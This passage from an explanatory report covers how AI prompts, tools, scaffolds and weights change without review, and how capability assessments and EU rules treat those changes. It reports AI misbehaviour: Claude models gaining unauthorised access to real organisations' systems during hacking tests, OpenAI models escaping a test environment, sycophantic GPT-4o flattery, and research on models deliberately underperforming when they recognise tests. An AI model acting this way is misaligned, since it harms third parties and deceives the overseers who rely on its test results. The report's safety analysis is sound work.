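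The analysis can still show the limits of what a prompt edit can affect. A new sentence in the prompt doesn't change the access limit, so the agent still can't alter a machine's status. The factory can keep its test results for the access limit and focus new tests on the answers and bookings that the edit could affect. This works only for harms that an independent part of the system blocks. Nothing outside the model stops the agent from telling the technician the wrong stopping time.

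### Restricting operators to an approved list

One answer to these problems could be to let operators use only prompts and tools from a list that an assessor has tested. Choosing from four fixed prompts is like setting a parameter with four values. It then doesn't matter that English has no defined semantics, because the assessor can test every wording in use and doesn't need to predict what a new one will do.

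The list also has to restrict combinations. In the example with ten tools, the operator could offer only five fixed bundles instead of a separate switch for each tool. With three effort levels and four prompts, this leaves 60 configurations and 18,000 runs. The factory's agent may need only one configuration, with one prompt, one effort level and two tools, which would take 300 runs for each behaviour tested.

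Templates allow a little more freedom. An approved prompt could have blanks for the machine's number and the reply language, each filled from a fixed list. An operator could also assemble a prompt from approved paragraphs, much as an engineer combines ready-made functions in a limited variability language. This is riskier because a paragraph's effect on a model may depend on the paragraphs around it, whereas a timer function does the same job whatever an engineer connects to it. The assembled prompt therefore needs its own tests.

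These restrictions make a general-purpose model less useful. Operators buy access to one because they can put it to a new use by writing a page of instructions. With an approved list, each new use has to wait for an assessment, and so does an urgent correction, such as an instruction to stop relying on a faulty manual. Allowing only five bundles of tools also rules out 1,019 of the 1,024 possible combinations, including some that would be useful and safe.

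That is often a good trade for a product with a narrow purpose. A factory loses little if its maintenance agent can't write poetry or analyse sales. A developer that sells access to thousands of businesses would have far more to test. If 5,000 operators each submitted one new prompt a month, 300 trials of each would take 1.5 million runs a month, before any tests of the tools. The developer could keep a list for medical or industrial customers, but its general service would still have to accept prompts it has never seen.

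Even a strict list doesn't cover everything that reaches the model. A technician can paste a page of instructions into her message, and a newly filed manual can add text that no assessor has read. An approved tool that runs code and can reach the factory's network may also let the agent write a program that does the same job as a tool the assessor rejected. The approval therefore has to state which files, accounts and machines each tool can reach, and the operator has to enforce those limits outside the model.

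## How do configurations change without being reviewed?

An approved list of prompts and tools helps only if every change to the running system goes through the people who keep the list. Several AI companies have published accounts of incidents in which changes didn't go through review. Sometimes an employee bypassed it. Other changes came from the model's provider, from strangers who controlled a tool or a web page, or from the system itself. In one case, the description of a test environment was wrong for months.

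### Edits that bypass review

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes and edited Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the editor or explain how the edit got through. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another controversy in February.

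Stricter access rights would probably have prevented the May edit. A review that staff merely agree to follow fails as soon as one person with access ignores it. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts that a second person had signed electronically, the editor could not have made the change alone. xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers.

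In July, Grok's instructions changed by another route, when an xAI update to code upstream of the bot added a set of obsolete instructions to its input. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which encouraged extremist replies to extremist posts.

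This change didn't require anyone to edit the prompt file, so a checksum of the stored prompt would still have matched the approved value. The quoted statement doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the code, but a reviewer could easily have treated it as an ordinary software update. To catch the change, the scaffold would have had to check the instructions just before sending them to the model, after every other program had added its part. Even then, it could compare only the fixed instructions with an approved checksum, because the same text contains the user's post and any search results, which differ with every request. An instruction that ends up in the variable part goes unchecked.

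### New behaviour behind an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a version whose weights had been changed by further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

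OpenAI had reviewed this update. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests looked good and trial users liked it.

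Outside OpenAI, the only record of the model was its name, which hadn't changed. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, someone who selected GPT-4o could have used the new weights with the old prompt, the new weights with the edited prompt, or the earlier weights. Anyone investigating a harmful conversation from those days would need a log of both the weights and the prompt, because all three configurations had the same name.

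A provider can also alter a product without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | Part | Dates live | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Inference settings | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
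| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the clearing at every turn | Scaffold | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The bug discarded the same kind of information as the scaffold that held GPT-6 Astra back on ARC-AGI-3. The word limits resemble an instruction to "keep answers short" that a factory might give its maintenance agent. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API noticed nothing, because none of the three changes affected it.

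Anthropic had reviewed these changes too. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Weeks of testing found no problem with the word limits. Anthropic found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. It now runs a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce performance.

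Anthropic's customers did not review the changes to Claude Code. A company that had assessed it in February was using a different configuration by April, although Anthropic had announced one of the changes, the new effort setting, inside the product. Pinning, which means requesting an exact version of a part instead of the latest one, would have helped. An operator can also send its own reasoning effort value with each request, so that a new default has no effect.

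Pinning a version preserves its faults as well as its good behaviour. A team that froze its copy of Claude Code at the end of March would have kept the memory bug after Anthropic fixed it. Pinning a model also depends on the provider keeping the old version running and unchanged. The operator can check for changes by rerunning a fixed set of tests, but needs statistics to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

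### Tools and documents that outsiders control

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, found that somebody had published a package called "postmark-mcp" under its name. Developers could install it to let an AI agent send email. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied every email to an outside server. An operator who had approved an earlier version and allowed automatic updates would have received the backdoor without changing anything.

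Pinning the package to an approved version and verifying its checksum would have kept the backdoor out if that version was clean. Someone who first installed the package at 1.0.16 would have had to inspect the code or watch where it sent data to detect the backdoor.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description for the model to read and a schema listing the inputs it accepts. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of these servers, found that their registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions. Among servers with more than one recorded version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had redirected requests to a different host. The registry had no way to notify people who had already installed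 a server that it had changed.

Many tools run on their supplier's computers, so the version number users see is only what the supplier reports. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks and compared the results. Seven tools drifted from their first answers, although every server still reported its original version. Three others also seemed to have changed, but the researchers' own test set-up had caused the differences. Sending test requests can therefore reveal changes that a version pin misses, but it can also produce false alarms.

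An operator can also compute a checksum of each tool's definition and ask for new approval when it changes, but the checksum has to cover the whole definition. In a test for *SchemaCaps* (2026), a server altered a file-reading tool in the middle of a session. It removed the restriction on which files the tool could read and added an input for a web address, but left the name and description unchanged. A security scanner called mcp-scan gave no warning because it hashed only the description. The protocol's standard Python software sent the wider request without asking anyone for approval.

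Hashing whole tool definitions creates a lot of approval work. *SchemaCaps* counts 2,004 new approvals for the existing tools in its data if operators pin whole definitions, 807 of them for edits to titles or descriptions only. Pinning only the schemas would require 1,197. People who have to approve hundreds of wording changes will probably stop reading them. But a model chooses and uses tools partly by their descriptions, so a change of wording can affect its behaviour. The less laborious method that *SchemaCaps* proposes ignores descriptions, and the paper acknowledges that a server could hide a change of behaviour behind a description-only edit.

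The amount of change also makes it hard to decide what to check. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote servers that still worked properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that re-examining only the tools that have changed before misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content, so that any edit cancels the approval, and regularly checking the complete list.

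Retrieved documents are even harder to control, because people often want them to change. xAI found that Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that these searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme came from Grok's failure in early July, which the model could now retrieve from the web. xAI responded by editing the prompt.

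No one can pin the web to a fixed version, and a checksum of search results would differ almost every time. A log of the retrieved passages would at least let an investigator see why the model gave an answer. The factory can control its agent more tightly, because a named engineer can approve each manual and the retrieval system can reject any file without an approved checksum. A product that answers questions about today's news can't work that way, but its operator can restrict the websites it searches and limit what the model may do after reading them.

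### Systems that rewrite themselves

Some assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. This memory is part of the system's input, so two people who open the same product may be using different configurations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Agents can also save skills, which are instructions or code that they write during one task and load for another.

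Rewriting the scaffold is a more drastic change. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which one AI agent improves another. The worker agent runs on the model gpt-oss-120b. After each round, the other agent reads the full log of the worker's attempts, writes a report on what went wrong and produces a new scaffold. When progress stalls, it can train the worker's weights instead.

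| Task | First scaffold | After scaffold rewrites | After weight training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges in Chinese cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics processor (1,500 divided by runtime in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from genetic data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

On the legal task, rewriting the scaffold nearly quadrupled accuracy with the weights fixed. On the graphics task, rewriting the scaffold made the code only about 14% faster, and training the weights produced almost all the gain. The first scaffold was machine-written and did badly, so some of the legal gain may come from fixing a poor start. The 70.1% may also be too high, because Hebbar and colleagues describe running candidate programs against the test cases while training the weights. They warn that the scaffold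 and the weights both adapt to one fixed scoring program, and that the result may be fragile outside it.

How the legal scores rose matters to an assessor as much as how far they rose. The rewritten scaffold relied on a conventional text classifier, a small statistical program that learns from labelled examples, so the agent had added a second trained component to the system. A record stating that gpt-oss-120b's weights were unchanged would have been accurate, but it would have left out the component that probably produced much of the increase.

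Access rights are the natural control for a loop like this, since an operator could let the agent write a new scaffold but not install it. The report that comes with each version could serve as a change request, and a person could test the new scaffold and approve or reject it. This review would slow the loop down and put people back into it, when the purpose of the research was to remove them. An operator who lets the loop run unattended should at least store every version, so that someone can restore the last one a person approved.

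This works less well for memory, which may change in every conversation. Comparing its checksum with an approved value would raise an alarm each time, and nobody will review every saved sentence. The operator can instead control the rules for what the agent may save. These might allow the factory's agent to remember a technician's language and shift but not any statement about which tests are necessary. The operator can also copy the memory before each session and test the agent with a variety of stored memories. If the memory accepts free text, however, the agent can still save a forbidden statement in different words.

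### A test environment that differed from its description

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks, some of which an outside company, Irregular, builds and helps to run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in some of these tests the prompt told the model it had no internet access when it did. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In six runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

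Nobody noticed the three incidents while they were happening. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its old records for anything similar. It went through 141,006 runs and identified the three incidents within a day or so. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything.

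The search had missed some records. In August, while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic could find these runs because it had logs, but the January incident had gone unnoticed in them for months.

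The prompt described the environment incorrectly. Pinned versions and checksums would not have caught this, because the model and the prompt were the intended ones. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test machine before each run would have been a simple check. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still makes sense if the connection is open by mistake, whereas the statement "you do not have internet access" becomes false.

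A connection test covers only the routes somebody thinks to try. OpenAI's models got out through a software flaw nobody knew about, and a check of the intended configuration would probably have passed. Anthropic has therefore added a classifier that monitors runs as they happen and blocks attempts to leave the test environment. The open connection was only part of the cause. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that its models had also dismissed good evidence that the systems were real.

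### Configuration audits

A configuration audit compares the running system with its record, item by item. For an AI product, the auditor would read the version names from the live servers and compute checksums of the full instructions and tool definitions in use. The auditor has to test other entries by experiment. To check that the factory's access limit works, the auditor has to order a change to a machine's status in a safe copy of the system and confirm that the system refuses.

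Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. Its models learn partly from practice tasks with automatic scoring, called "environments", and staff were producing these faster than the company could check them. Anthropic also discovered that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and scoring that a model could cheat. Each repaired environment had to be certified again before further use.

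Even so, flawed environments got through, some because they escaped detection and others because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Audits also miss changes that are made and reversed between them. Grok's obsolete instructions were live for 16 hours, so a daily audit could have missed them, and a weekly one could have missed Claude Code's word limits, which lasted four days. Automatic checks before every model call are better suited to such short-lived changes. Audits are more useful for finding parts that nobody recorded, like the text classifier in *SIA*.

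### Publishing system prompts

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could review each change. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) explains that people can read prompts far more easily than weights, and that a version history with reasons and approvals helps researchers and regulators find out when the instructions changed, why, and who changed them. Such a history may also reveal that a company's private instructions contradict its public promises.

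Outsiders used Grok's published prompt to try to explain its behaviour. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by the morning of 8 July users were blaming the new instructions, one of which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. xAI later blamed obsolete lines that its upstream code had added. If that account is right, people who studied the published prompt were looking at the wrong change, or at only part of the cause. They couldn't check xAI's explanation either, because a published file doesn't prove what text reached the model.

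Neumann and colleagues object, more basically, that a prompt records what a developer wants but doesn't establish what the model will do. A regulator that approved prompts by their wording could certify a model that doesn't follow them. A provider could also publish a reassuring prompt and train the model to behave differently. They want each version of the prompt to come with evidence of its effects, and they want developers to repeat the tests after every update to the prompt or its setting.

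Publishing system prompts also covers only one of the parts that can change. A public log of Claude Code's system prompt would have shown the word limits, but not the lower default effort or the bug that erased the model's reasoning. Readers who saw the word limits would probably have thought them harmless, as Anthropic did after weeks of testing.

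## Can an assessment cover configurations that do not exist yet?

An assessor can estimate the most that a model's weights could do in any configuration and add a margin for later improvements. If the total stays below the level the assessor considers dangerous, nobody has to repeat the capability tests when a prompt, tool or scaffold changes, because the estimate already covers the new configuration.

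This works only for capability. Almost any model will probably do something harmful under some prompt, so judging behaviour by the worst prompt would rule out nearly every model.

### The maximum over available configurations

Let *K*(*c*) be the score of configuration *c* on a test of some dangerous skill, and let *A*(*d*) be the set of configurations that people could put together on date *d*. For weights *w*, the assessor wants to know:

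*M*(*w*, *d*) = the highest *K*(*c*) among the configurations in *A*(*d*) that use *w*

Apart from chance variation, a tester's best result is only a lower bound on *M*. The tester may have missed a better configuration that was already available, so the assessor needs an allowance for weak elicitation. Somebody may also invent a better scaffold or tool after the test, so the assessor needs a further allowance that grows with time.

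### Five scaffolds on the same 300 issues

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far a single good scaffold can fall short of the maximum. It compares five leading open-source agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. All five ran on GPT-4o but used different prompts, workflows and tools.

The best scaffold solved 147 issues, or 49%. The five scaffolds solved 184 different issues between them, or 61%, but only 52 were solved by all five. The other four scaffolds each solved between 102 and 119 issues, so an assessor who tested only one of these would have recorded a score of 34% to 40%.

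Repeated runs of one scaffold also enlarge such a union. Suppose a scaffold always solves 100 of the 300 issues and solves another 94 half the time. It would average 147 per run, but five runs together would solve about 191. Hao and colleagues do not describe reruns that would separate this effect from differences between scaffolds. The best scaffold's lead of at least 28 issues over the others is probably too large to be due to chance, but nobody can tell how much of the 37-issue gap between 147 and 184 comes from the scaffolds.

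Whether the user can recognise a successful attempt may matter more for a safety estimate. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attack worked, so they can try five scaffolds in turn, and 184 is the relevant figure. Someone following the model's instructions for making a chemical can't check them as easily. If they have to trust the first answer, 147 is closer to what they get from the model.

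### Expressing gains as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put improvements of this kind on a common scale. They reviewed new tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. They also included further training on better data, which changes the weights. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

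1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the improvement to the same model and measure the new score, *p*\*.
3. Estimate the amount of training computation, *C*′, that a model would need to score *p*\* without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One example uses mathematical word problems. The model wrote 100 candidate solutions, and a second model, trained to recognise correct ones, chose which to submit. With this help, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion weights that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the computation used for the original training, but answering each question took about 200 times as much computation as before.

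Most of the improvements in the review had gains above 5, and some above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did. Many people can therefore afford to improve a leading model that only a few companies could afford to train, and the original developer may never learn of the changes.

The unit works badly for agents. If no model can do a task without a web browser or a command line, no amount of extra training can match the score a model gets with one, so the ratio has no meaning. The unit can also produce absurd values. For one combination of further training and majority voting, the estimated gain was 6 on a set of school mathematics problems and 1,200,000 on a harder set. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their own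 methods look good.

Recent scaffold studies, including those by Starace and by Liu and Han, report scores without converting them into equivalent compute. This makes results from different benchmarks hard to combine, but it suits a safety assessment because an assessor can compare a score directly with a threshold.

### When newer models build scaffolds for older ones

The people and programs that build scaffolds for a model can become more skilled after its weights are frozen. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody knows, believes or wants. Each builder received 195 questions with answers and could revise its scaffold as often as it liked. The researchers then ran each finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions.

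| Who built the scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Average score |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score, and the best reached 91.2%. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 61.9% without a scaffold. A tester who had relied on GPT-5.4-mini to build its own scaffold would have estimated its average score at 68.1%. A newer scaffold builder then added 19 points without changing the model's weights.

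The human-designed scaffold still scored highest, so skilled people could already get a high score from the model. In this study, the newer builders made most of that scaffold's gain available to people who lack the skill to design one.

In the best run, fixed code or rules answered 86% of the questions without using GPT-5.4-mini. In one run with a scaffold written by Opus 4.7, the code or rules answered practically all of the questions and got 87.9% right, so almost any other model in place of GPT-5.4-mini would have scored the same. Much of the apparent gain in what the weights can do therefore comes from a program that another model wrote. To measure how much danger the old weights add, an assessor should also run the scaffold without them and compare the two scores.

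Anyone who can ask GPT-5.5 to write a scaffold for an older model could also ask it to do the task itself. An increase in the older model's maximum capability therefore matters most when the newer model would refuse the task but would still write a harmless-looking scaffold, or when someone wants to run the older model's weights privately, without monitoring.

The main experiments in ReCreate support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 built scaffolds for GPT-5-mini, using about 20 example tasks for each field. With these scaffolds, GPT-5-mini averaged 66.2% over 13 benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of three human-designed methods. When GPT-5-mini built the scaffolds itself, they failed to beat the human designs in most fields. The builder's ability evidently limited the result, and the models that can serve as builders keep improving.

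Stronger models have less to gain from scaffolding. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose by 26 points, while that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%, rose by 11. In 9 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks, Gemini scored lower with a scaffold than without one. An assessor should probably allow for larger gains when a model's score is far from the maximum.

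### How testers look for the maximum

The allowance for weak elicitation depends on how thoroughly the tester has searched for better techniques. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes how its researchers search. They start with a baseline and a pilot study, fix gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques until they run out of ones that might help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The protocol still expresses the possible gains in the older unit, as equivalent to between 5 and 20 times as much training compute.

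The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice. The network's ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It recommends dividing the test questions into three separate groups:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
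- 20–30% for the final score, which the tester must not look at while tuning.

Without this division, a tester may pick the prompt that happened to suit those particular questions, and the reported score will be too high. The inflated score makes the search look more successful than it was, and an assessor may then set too small an allowance for what the search missed. This is a risk even in a safety assessment, where a score that is too high would otherwise err on the side of caution.

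The network also tells testers to record every setting they tried and discarded, the company that served the model, and whether the safeguards were on. An assessor can use that record to judge the allowance. The assessor could justify a much larger allowance if the testers had tried three prompts and no tools than if they had tried 200 configurations with a command line.

The network's document defines elicitation as reaching a level relevant to the purpose of the test, which need not be the maximum, so a tester can follow its advice without trying to estimate *M*. It also leaves agent evaluations out of scope and refers testers to other guidance, such as METR's example protocol, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. The most recent shared advice therefore says least about tools and scaffolds, which have produced some of the largest gains.

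The network builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March 2026. Both the draft and the network's document deal with benchmark tests of language models.

### A hypothetical expiry date

Suppose a developer measures hacking skill on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has decided that the model needs stronger protection once anyone could get a score of 70 out of it. After a thorough search, the best configuration scores 55. The assessor allows 5 points for weak elicitation and expects better tools and scaffolds to add 1 point a month. The conclusion that the model is below the threshold lasts for:

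(70 − 55 − 5) ÷ 1 = 10 months

If the tests end on 1 March, the conclusion expires the following 1 January. The period starts when the tests end, not when the model is released, so a developer that launches the model on 1 June has seven months left.

| Growth per month | Allowance of 5 points for weak elicitation | Allowance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 20 months | 10 months |
| 1 point | 10 months | 5 months |
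| 2 points | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 4 points | 2.5 months | 5 weeks |

The assessor knows least about the growth rate. A tester can estimate it by keeping the old weights and running them every few months with the newest scaffolds. AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. If the best score after six months is 58, the conclusion holds for another seven months with the same allowances. If the best score is 66, the conclusion has already expired, because 66 plus the allowance of 5 exceeds the threshold of 70, even though nobody has yet seen the model reach it.

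Chance can also use up the margin. If the score of 55 is the percentage of tasks the model solved in a final group of 75, its 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, which is more than the 10 points left for growth. Narrowing this to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 tasks. An assessor with a small test should therefore start from the top of the interval, which in this example would make the model fail immediately.

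A developer can also leave a margin by setting a low pass mark. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold met once the model passed half the tasks. This gives an earlier warning than requiring reliable success, but a developer can't tell from it how many months the margin will last.

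Company frameworks mention such buffers, and some provide for periodic review, but they sometimes give little reasoning for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework at 25% for its treatment of later improvements and asks for forecasts to show that its buffer is wide enough. It also points out that reasoning models need particular attention, because a user can often improve them by paying for more computation per answer.

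### Scaffolds that nobody has thought of

An assessment that assumes steady monthly growth can miss a sudden large gain from a single invention. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort rose by 80 points when a new scaffold let it keep its reasoning between moves. In the hypothetical example, a scaffold that added 11 points would invalidate the conclusion on the day it was published, even if the assessment had not yet expired.

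A test on the day of the assessment can't put a firm upper limit on such gains. Davidson and colleagues expect some techniques to bring only one-time gains, since the obvious ways to choose among several answers may be hard to improve on much, but they expect tools and agent designs to keep improving. Past growth can therefore help set the margin, but it can't guarantee that the margin will be large enough. The assessor also needs a rule for retesting early when a scaffold brings an unusually large gain on similar tasks.

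A developer that serves its model over a network can use a smaller margin because it can monitor requests and answers for signs of a dangerous new use, then restrict a feature or limit how often a customer calls the model. This helps only if the developer recognises the new scaffold from the requests, which may be difficult when each request contains one harmless-looking step of a larger task.

### Models that underperform in tests

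The allowance for weak elicitation assumes that the tester made an honest attempt to find the model's best performance and fell short. An allowance of five points might make up for a poor choice of prompt, but not for a model that can score 90 and gives wrong answers when it recognises a test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests a test, and that it may detect a test without mentioning it in its output. A score may also be low because the company serving the model compressed the weights to save money, or because a tester running a downloaded model formatted the input wrongly. The network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores. This would catch many set-up faults, but not a model that also underperforms in the developer's own tests.

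*The Elicitation Game* notes that people have found hidden capabilities in real models, sometimes long after release. To study the problem, the researchers trained language models to conceal certain skills unless the input contained a password, then tested whether various elicitation techniques could bring the skills out. Because researchers know what a password-protected model can do, they can measure how much of the skill each technique recovers. A technique that works on these models may not work on a model that learned to hold back by itself, since no one knows how such a model would do it.

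If the assessor thinks deliberate underperformance is plausible, no sensible margin can allow for it. The margin would have to cover most of the scale, and almost no model could pass. A low score supports a safety conclusion only alongside separate evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

### Weights that nobody can recall

An expiry date is useful only if someone can act when it arrives. A developer that hosts its model can retest it, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw it, but it can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

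The margin for a published model would therefore have to last as long as people use it. In the hypothetical example, 1 point a month for five years adds up to 60 points. With the same threshold and the same allowance for weak elicitation, the developer could publish the model only if it scored 5 or less:

70 − 5 − 60 = 5

This is probably too strict. Gains from better scaffolds are likely to slow as an old model approaches the limit of what its weights can contribute, and after five years people may have far more capable models. Publishing a weak model would then add little danger, even with an excellent scaffold. But that argument depends on what other developers release and how well they protect it. The developer who publishes the weights controls neither, so a safety conclusion that holds for only ten months can't justify a permanent release.

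### The cost of assuming the worst

Treating every product as its worst case can block safe uses. If the weights behind the factory's maintenance agent could score 80 for hacking with a command line and a specialised scaffold, the developer has good reason to guard the weights and restrict who gets those tools. The factory should still be allowed to use the agent to book tests, because the access limits keep the agent away from anything it could attack.

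Assuming the worst case can also lead an assessor to demand protection against attacks that hardly anyone could afford. Some of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed made each answer 80 to 200 times as expensive to produce. AISI uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different technical skills, knowledge of the field and computing budgets. An assessor could restrict *A*(*d*) to configurations that a specified attacker could build and run, for example one person with $10,000 and no experience of building agents. The estimate of *M* would then be lower and more realistic, but it would need frequent revision, because newer models that write good scaffolds would make up for some of that person's missing experience.

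If the estimate of *M* is already above the threshold, the assessor can't argue that the model lacks the skill, and no margin or expiry date will help. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this has happened for some kinds of hacking. A developer that still wants to sell such a model has to argue that safeguards and access limits prevent the harm. That argument holds only for configurations that include them, so the developer has to control the safeguards and limits as configuration items and assess the effect of any change to them.

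## What do laws and company frameworks count as a change?

Some European and American rules for advanced AI treat a new tool, more computation per answer or a new use as a reason to reassess, even if the weights are the same, while others count only further training. The rules don't require a new assessment every time someone edits a prompt. They also differ on who has to act, which isn't always the party that made the change.

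### Two levels of reassessment in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers changes around the weights in the most detail. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed this voluntary code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. The underlying duties are binding, and the Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

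Measure 1.2 of the safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, sets up two levels of reassessment. At the lower level, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life, which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do. The code's list of affordances and similar sources of risk includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems. The lighter tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

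The code lists example triggers for a light test but lets the developer choose which to use, and the developer has to describe and justify that choice in a written framework. A developer could schedule a light test whenever it gives the model a new tool or doubles the computation allowed per answer. It could also choose only time and training compute as triggers, in which case a new tool would not prompt a light test.

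The upper level is a full assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. A developer has to do this before it puts a model on the market, and again when the conditions of Measure 7.6 are met. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This resembles an impact analysis under IEC 61508, but the code requires a log of what changed in the report and why, not a list of affected parts and tests to redo.

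### What triggers a full assessment

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

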